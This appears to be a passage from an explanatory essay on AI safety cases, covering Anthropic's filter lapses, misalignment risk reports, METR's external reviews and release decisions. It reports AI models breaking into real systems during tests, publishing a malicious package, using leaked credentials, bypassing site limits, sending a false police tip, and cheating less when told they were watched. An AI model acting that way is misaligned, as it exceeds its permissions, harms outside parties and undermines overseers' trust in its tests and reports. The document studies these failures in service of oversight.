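In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

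None of this required a clever jailbreak. The February case failed because it wrongly assumed that the safeguards were running everywhere, and more red-teaming of the public product would not have caught that. A developer could test this assumption with little effort by sending harmless trial requests through every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and checking that the filters respond. Anthropic says it published the details partly so that other developers would look for the same problem. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was more careless than other developers or more open about its mistakes.

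### The cost to legitimate research

Strict filters block a lot of useful work. Anthropic routes Fable 5 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, Opus 5. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It also says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so researchers lose access to the model where it could help them most.

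Because attackers are rare, a filter will inevitably block some legitimate requests. Suppose 1 in 100,000 biology requests is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and about 100,000 legitimate ones, or more than 1,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one. A company might reasonably accept that ratio if one attack could kill thousands of people, but the ratio is much harder to defend if the blocked users could have found the same information elsewhere.

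Human reviewers struggle with the same decisions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of possible support for biological weapons. One was a grant application for experiments that would have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. Such work can lead to better vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do it at a military research institute, which was one reason Anthropic became suspicious, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026). Common Dreams reports that Anthropic closed the accounts of researchers in these cases although it had found no concrete instance of a scientist with harmful intentions. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced", as Capital FM reported in *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026).

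Anthropic's planned remedy is trusted access, which would let vetted biologists use the full model. This is better than relying on a filter to infer a stranger's intentions from one prompt. But the filters are off for exempted users, so the safety case then depends on vetting and continued monitoring of those users, both of which the contractor platforms lacked.

### Models with published weights

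Clymer and colleagues limit their case to assistants that people reach through the developer's servers. Every safeguard in the table of layers except refusal training works only if the developer controls access to the model. If Heron's developer published the weights, anyone could run Heron on their own computers without filters, an account or logs, and could retrain it to stop refusing.

A developer that had published its model's weights could release a safer version, but it could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. The example safety case tolerates a sudden failure of the safeguards because the developer can respond within a month, which it could not do if the weights were published.

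The developer would need a different argument. It could argue again that Heron is unable to cause serious harm, but it would have to show this for a version without refusal training, used by people who can train it further. That argument would also have to last, because the margin for better tools, which covered a year in the cyber example, would eventually run out, and the developer could not then withdraw the model. Removing dangerous material before training is one precaution that remains in place when others have the weights, though the developer would have to show that they could not easily restore the knowledge.

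A developer could also argue that open models make society better at defending itself, and that this outweighs the danger. Clymer and colleagues mention this argument but leave it out of their case. The developer would have to compare what defenders and attackers gain, and show that the defences would be ready in time.

Open models also limit what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. One commentator, writing on ai.rud.is about cyberattacks, thinks freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If open models also became as capable as closed ones in biology, determined attackers blocked by Heron's filters would mostly switch to another model. Heron's marginal risk would then be small, but its filters would still block the work of researchers who kept using it.

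## Showing that the system will not cause harm of its own accord

Claim 5 in Heron's safety case is that the model will not try to cause a catastrophe of its own accord, whereas filters and account checks exist to stop people from misusing it. The claim matters most inside the company, where Heron may write security software, run experiments and help train its successor.

This claim is harder to support than the others because Heron may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that Heron is dangerously misaligned. If testing would expose a dangerous Heron nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If a dangerous Heron would recognise most of the tests and be exposed only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. To judge how much a clean result should reassure them,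 the reviewer has to know how well Heron can hide misalignment, and the evidence about that also comes largely from tests.

Developers also use AI to produce much of the evidence. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wanted to show that its training tasks did not reward models for seeking power, so it had Claude Opus 4.5 score the tasks from 0 (no concern) to 100. Excluding a few on which the grader failed to run, no task scored above 18. Anthropic was assessing Opus 4.6, the direct successor to Opus 4.5, so the grader might well have missed any fault the two models shared.

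### From the pilot to February 2026

Anthropic had practised this kind of argument the year before. Its policy at the time would eventually require it to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from misaligned models and reduced them to acceptable levels. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial version of this case for Claude Opus 4. It concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

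Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They did not think this was enough, so they also examined each of the most likely routes to harm. The full report, Anthropic (2025), relies largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that this level met a target. That was honest, but it left readers without a standard for judging whether the risk was acceptable. METR and an internal review team accepted the risk rating but doubted parts of the argument.

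The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 makes four claims:

- Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with persistent dangerous goals. Customers had used Opus 4.5 widely without any warning signs, and researchers who tried to train misaligned models on purpose found it hard to make them consistent or subtle.
- Anthropic's tests and investigations found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
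- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the people testing it.
- Opus 4.6 is too limited, both at reasoning out of sight and at carrying out long plans, to do ambitious harm despite the safeguards.

The reviewer in the example needs the third claim, but the evidence for it was mixed. When testers told Opus 4.6 to complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, it did so significantly better than earlier models. Anthropic found this concerning but did not think it undermined the other conclusions.

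The first claim resembles the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Anthropic recognised this danger and wrote that nobody could use such an argument to clear all its future models. The argument works only if the previous model was similar and not much weaker, and had a clean record.

The tests had also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission, and in internal use it had aggressively collected login credentials. Anthropic thought the model was simply trying to finish its tasks, and that such failures were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

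Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) extended the assessment to Mythos Preview in April. In June, the system card for Mythos 5 rated the alignment risk "very low", though its summary listed the risk as "low" until Anthropic corrected it. Seven weeks after the correction, the company raised the rating to "low".

### The argument in August 2026

Anthropic's August report covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, as of 15 July. Under the report's definition, which thezvi quotes, a computation inside a model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for the model, and if it could plausibly influence the model's output. Such a computation counts as misaligned even if nobody can observe it.

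In the threat model, a misaligned model has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions there, which makes severe harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, which fall into pairs:

- The model spoils safety research, either by making too little effort in general or by undermining particular projects.
- It helps future misaligned models, through flaws in code or through their training data.
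- It escapes control, by copying itself out of the company or by running inside it without permission.
- It undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then divides the misalignment that could lead to such harm into three kinds. For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

chance that it exists × harm it would do if nobody intervened × share of that harm that nobody prevents

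Anthropic rates most of these factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nobody intervened | Share that nobody prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low (chance and harm together) | Included in the previous column | Low |

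Most of the ratings depend on the claim that the models probably cannot secretly work against Anthropic's oversight. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without leaving a trace in their written working, and at disguising their actions. If models can't misbehave secretly, the absence of any sign of severe misbehaviour is good evidence that there was none. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model able to misbehave secretly might also recognise the tests for that ability.

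The next step is to assess the models' tendencies. Anthropic has seen misaligned behaviour, but considers it a by-product of trying to do the assigned task well. It thinks severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, partly because earlier models with similar training showed none. It also argues that the models it deliberately trained to misbehave did so conspicuously, though it became less sure of this argument after OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. There it relies largely on its experience and on how many things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe.

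Monitoring supports the last column of the table. Anthropic argues that a model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that the company would probably notice at least one of them.

thezvi doubts the "somewhat low" in that column. If a model were misaligned across many situations and nobody knew, detection would already have failed, so there would be little reason to expect Anthropic to prevent the harm.

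The argument's last two claims are that the eight pathways cover enough of the risk and that the risk of deliberately planted misalignment is low. thezvi objects to the first claim, arguing that Anthropic chose the eight dangers and then prepared for them, so its success with those is weak evidence about how it would handle dangers it did not think of.

### The new rating and Model 2

According to thezvi, Anthropic thought these arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become more uncertain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. So the company raised the rating as a general precaution, without changing any particular step of the argument. That was sensible, because an argument can be wrong even when each of its claims looks reasonable. But it also means that readers can't tell from the argument what would raise the rating to "medium",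 the rating thezvi would be inclined to give.

thezvi also notices an inconsistency. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately planted misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

Axios reported that Model 2 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time and that the company did not plan to release it. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On one internal test, models have to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

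Keeping Model 2 inside the company protects the public from misuse but does little to prevent sabotage, because most of the eight pathways involve the developer's own work. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely, and first tried it in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one for the risk report, and most of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model.

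### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic found the incidents behind the new rating by rereading old transcripts. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three incidents on 30 July, and the company found a fourth in August.

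In all four cases, Claude was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It realised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.
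- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It said the models arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation, because they had been told so in their instructions.

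On 9 September, Anthropic revised this explanation and identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that could cause harm. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

The most worrying evidence came from Mythos 5. When investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information from the incident separately, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly written this in only three cases, about 1%. The investigators also replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might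 be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when a message stated unmistakably that it was on the public internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so the misconfiguration does not explain all such actions.

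### What each kind of evidence can show

**Behavioural tests** put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, for example, found models secretly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. Such a result proves that a model will misbehave in at least one setting, but good behaviour in a test proves less because the model may behave differently in another setting. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that short tests can miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions.

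After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The gap suggests that newer models behave better. But the rates are hard to interpret, because whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. Nobody can tell from such a test what the model would do in a situation it considered real.

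**Audits** are broader searches in which an investigator, often another AI, adapts the scenarios to what the model does. They can find problems that nobody thought to test for. But before the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's audits had found no sign of misalignment that severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed evidence about whether it was real or simulated.

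Anthropic's tests also failed to settle whether to train Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic made one version with the exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. This also weakens the argument from earlier models, because a fairly small change in training probably made Mythos 5 worse without the tests clearly showing it.

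In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Opus 4.8 to seek reward by cheating. thezvi reports that it cheated noticeably less when they told it they were testing for cheating, and that it seemed well aligned in settings with no sign of a grader. It would have passed an audit made up of such settings. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the same model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did.

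**Studying internal activity** does not depend on the model's honesty. One of Anthropic's tools turns activity inside the model into descriptions in ordinary language. In the Mythos 5 case, the results weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure than its statements implied. The tool can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats a finding as meaningful only when a second tool supports it.

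Anthropic still has more confidence in a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Yet written reasoning misled the company in July. The answers can also depend on who the model thinks will read them. When investigators described a question as a private note that the operators would not see, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13%. Anthropic says the effect is not large, but it bears directly on whether a model conceals what it knows, and the August argument depends on ruling out such concealment.

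**Records of real use** avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they only help if somebody reads them. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August, six months after it published its report on Opus 4.6. The break-in involved an early version of the model, so it does not prove that the finished model would have done the same, but it does show that "no warning signs" partly meant that nobody had looked in the right place.

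Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed because there were too many for people to read. The search found no further cases as severe as the four. Records also can't rule out that a model has behaved well for months because it could not risk getting caught. Anthropic conceded in February that this might happen, though it thought this very unlikely without earlier failures.

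### Real websites, and what is left of the argument

Parts of the August argument still hold after Anthropic's September assessment. The models had pursued only the tasks they had been given, had not worked together and had not tried to hide what they did. Mythos 5 published malware where its investigators could see it, which suggests that it was not pursuing a secret plan. Anthropic also thought that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

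A month later, the company disclosed milder misbehaviour in tasks unrelated to attacks. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as instructed. Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server to complete a calculation. Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee while helping a company researcher.

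In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while doing example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic thought the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic has cut back on tests with internet access and built tools to detect and block such behaviour. The cases matter for the safety argument because they show the same tendency to push past limits in ordinary work. They also show that Anthropic can take months to notice misbehaviour that a model made no effort to hide.

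Critics think the company blamed the test set-up too quickly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back that position. The contrast in the letter is misleading, because the September findings show that a model can be misaligned without having a goal of its own.

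Other critics object to what the risk reports leave out. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that misalignment could spread among models after release, and that this will become more likely as companies let models keep more memory and share more information. Tests before release would not detect misalignment that a model picked up afterwards. Redwood found explicit discussion of this risk for a particular model only in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. It also found no substantive analysis of loss of control in Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1.

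thezvi's main complaint is that the August threat model covers deliberate harm and excludes honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The narrower definition makes the argument tidier, but a careless model with access to critical systems could do a lot of damage without any bad intention. Claim 5 in Heron's safety case has the same gap, since it says only that Heron will not *try* to cause a catastrophe. Heron's developer would need a further claim about accidents, with its own evidence of how the model behaves when a task goes wrong.

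## Having outsiders check the case

thezvi could object to Anthropic's threat model because Anthropic had published it. Checking the evidence that stays inside a company takes external review, in which outsiders assess the company's argument and see more than the public does.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its own search for break-ins had missed. The set included the fourth incident, as Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

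### What a reviewer needs

To judge Heron's safety case properly, a reviewer needs:

- **The unredacted argument.** METR needed the private version of the August report to work out how close Anthropic was to its acceleration threshold.
- **The underlying data.** A summary can contain mistakes that only the raw results reveal.
- **Access to the model and the staff.** Anyone can try prompts on a finished product. To learn how the developer trained it, or how well the monitoring works, a reviewer has to see internal records and question people.
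- **Time before the decision.** A review that arrives after the release can't influence it.
- **Freedom to publish.** If the developer could have blocked a bad review, readers learn less from a good one.
- **No financial stake.** Fees and shares are the obvious problems, but the prospect of a job at the company is one too.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, as thezvi points out, committed the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.4 requires outside review in some circumstances but not for every report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, though according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

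The policy also allows a report to go to reviewers when the models it covers are already in use. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1. A review on this schedule can lead to fixes and a better report next time, but the company has to decide on each release without it.

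### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, since October 2025.

| Published | Subject | METR's access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report (Opus 4) | Unredacted report, internal evidence, written answers, one formal staff interview | Risk very low, reasoning mostly clear |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk very low but not negligible, several supporting claims weak |
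| May 2026 | Automated research, February risk report | Extra non-public material | Risk very low, but the report did not show it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August risk report | Internal version of the report only | Risk probably low, but the report's methods were inadequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August risk report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold |

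METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a ten-week review in which METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic had to state, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform, and whether METR lacked any tool that improved the model's performance. To check the answers, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

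One item on the checklist led to a correction. METR asked how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. A model penalised for writing down a bad intention may learn to hide the intention rather than give it up. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

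METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4. It mainly disputed how much the clean transcripts proved, because a model might pursue a simple bad aim without needing to reason about it in writing.

METR was more critical in March, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Opus 4.6. It again accepted the overall rating, but was "uncertain" whether the model was incapable of hiding misaligned goals from its testers. Anthropic had relied on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to detect new and worrying abilities. In its own tests, METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

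Anthropic's private answers did not always reassure METR. For instance, the company admitted that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about Opus 4.6, but it also made METR expect slightly more undetected errors in the other experiments.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer in March could fairly use that evidence, but a developer cannot have it when deciding whether to release a model. The record was also worse than it looked, because nobody knew yet that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

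METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, gave the harshest verdict. It examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have swayed the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

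METR also found a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Six months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold in this way.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

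Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had much less material, since they saw only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence did.

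### Right conclusion, failed argument

In both May and October, METR accepted a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. The argument matters even when the conclusion is right, because developers reuse their arguments for the next model, and one that happened to lead to the right answer once may not do so again.

Suppose testing leaves a 5% chance that Heron is misaligned, and that a misaligned Heron would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing to cause a catastrophe. The risk is

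0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

The developer then builds Heron 2, which gets exactly the same results on the same alignment tests. Heron 2 is much more capable, though, and if misaligned it would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe:

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The risk has grown a hundredfold, but the alignment results haven't changed. A developer that attributed Heron's low rating to those results would give Heron 2 the same rating, while one that knew the rating depended on Heron's limits would know it had to assess Heron 2 from scratch.

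The reasons for a reviewer's agreement matter as much as the agreement. METR makes these reasons clearer in its longer reviews by separately grading whether the developer provided enough information, whether the reasoning holds up, and whether METR agrees with the claim. "METR agrees that the risk is low" is an accurate summary of the October review, but it omits METR's reasons, which a reader would most need to know when considering the next model.

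In May, METR brought in its own evidence, which gave the public a better estimate of the risk but left Anthropic's case as weak as before. If the burden of proof really lay with the developer, METR would have returned the case and waited for a better one.

### Four companies at once

The reviews of Anthropic's reports began with an argument Anthropic had written. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information.

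METR asked whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they run inside a company without its permission and pursue their own goals. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR judged the agents' means by setting them hard, open-ended tasks, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It judged motive by collecting real incidents of misbehaviour, which METR (2026) plotted by how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted. Opportunity depended on each company's defences. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR researcher David Rein worked inside Anthropic as an attacker and found several weaknesses that a model could exploit.

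METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have made it highly robust, so a company that noticed it could presumably still have shut it down. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) includes this important qualification about robustness, but 80,000 Hours leaves it out. METR also excluded indirect ways for AI to undermine human control, so the finding covers only part of the risk.

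METR considers periodic reviews of a whole company more promising than a review of each model at its release. A company-wide review also covers models that are never released and monitoring systems that several models share, and reviewers don't have to finish it in the week before a launch. But developers will release some models between reviews, so it works best alongside some kind of check before release.

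### Testing by governments

Government institutes have done more of that checking. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint pre-release test of a model, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release.

FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* shows what outside testing can contribute. The Anthropic model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some cases when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. When the testers tried jailbreaks, it gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

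In Heron's safety case, these results would be evidence for the biology and cyber claims. They would not show whether the list of threat models was complete or whether the conclusion followed, so a government test can't replace a review of the argument. Heron's developer would need both, since most of METR's reviews included little or no new testing of the models.

Governments also depend on the companies for access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in September 2026. But CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that Anthropic had not shared Mythos 5.1 with any security body outside the United States. The British institute's absence was a loss, since its testing of Mythos 5 had found unauthorised actions on the live internet. American officials also rely on voluntary access under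 the June order.

### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic changed its terms on 15 October 2026, after engaging Jurkovic and colleagues for their review. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can dispute these redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

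Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside reviewers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Reviewers in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. These limits are unfortunate, because the chapter concerns one of the gravest threats and follows the disclosure that the filters had been off for eleven months on the contractor platforms. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

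These terms meet several of the reviewer's needs, but critics have raised four objections.

**Redactions.** Information that reveals a model's risks can also be a trade secret, so some conflict between disclosure and confidentiality is unavoidable. METR found the redactions in the first two reports reasonable overall. Later redactions have mattered more. The examples missing from the public August report concerned the quality of Anthropic's monitoring, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's November study of acceleration. METR responds by stating whether its conclusions depend on redacted material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, though they still cannot check it.

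Because access is voluntary, the companies choose their reviewers and can stop inviting them. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, found that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. So far, METR's experience with Anthropic is some evidence against this worry, since it published a damaging review in May and got far better access in October. But this is one reviewer at one company, and Anthropic could change its mind.

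Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News's *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The agreement may make it more awkward for any of them to refuse an evaluation.

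**Personal ties.** METR disclosed in May that some of its employees are socially close to people who work at AI companies. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that one co-author of the acceleration study received a job offer from Anthropic during the study and declined it. It also reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who co-led the four-company study, is married to Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board. There is no evidence that ties like these changed a finding, and the criticisms METR has published suggest that it can resist them.

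METR told Mother Jones that it takes no money from AI companies and tries to be open about its terms because it considers minimising such pressures extremely important. No employee held shares in Anthropic at the time of the study, and METR now requires anyone in the co-author's position to withdraw. Rules can deal with job offers and shares, but friendships are harder to regulate, and a reviewer may not notice their influence.

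In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. Six people with employee-level access also have to read as much as employees do, and they will probably miss things.

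Reviewers who can read only some of a company's records are more likely to find a problem that appears in many of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 internal records and the reviewers can read a random 100. If ten records reveal the same serious problem, the reviewers have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one record reveals it, the chance is 10%. A small team will therefore probably find bad habits but miss a single bad setting, like the one that switched off Anthropic's filters. A good safety case improves these odds by showing the reviewers which records its argument depends on, so they don't have to pick at random.

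Hiring more reviewers would help, but few people qualify. Anthropic's requirements, as listed by Clubic, include a deep understanding of how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to be aligned. People usually learn this by working at an AI company or closely with one, so the best-qualified reviewers often have the most friends at these companies. METR's embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, which limits one source of influence. Developers could also pair such specialists with people from fields like nuclear safety or accident investigation, who know less about AI but have more practice at telling a company that its argument is flawed.

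## Deciding whether to release

Even if a reviewer finds a safety case weak, someone inside the company decides whether to release the model. That decision depends on who has the power to stop a launch and what they have read.

### Who decides, and on what papers

At OpenAI, the decision starts with an internal Capabilities Report, which gives the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper research first. If the model has crossed one, staff also write an internal Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk and the known limits of the evidence.

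The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI wants the group's demands to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

The group has no veto. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, including any decision to accept a residual risk, and can do so without the group's participation. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. The main check on the chief executive is the board, which can reverse decisions and has a Safety and Security Committee to review them. To use that power well, the board has to hear of a problem before the launch, because afterwards it would have to withdraw a product that customers already rely on.

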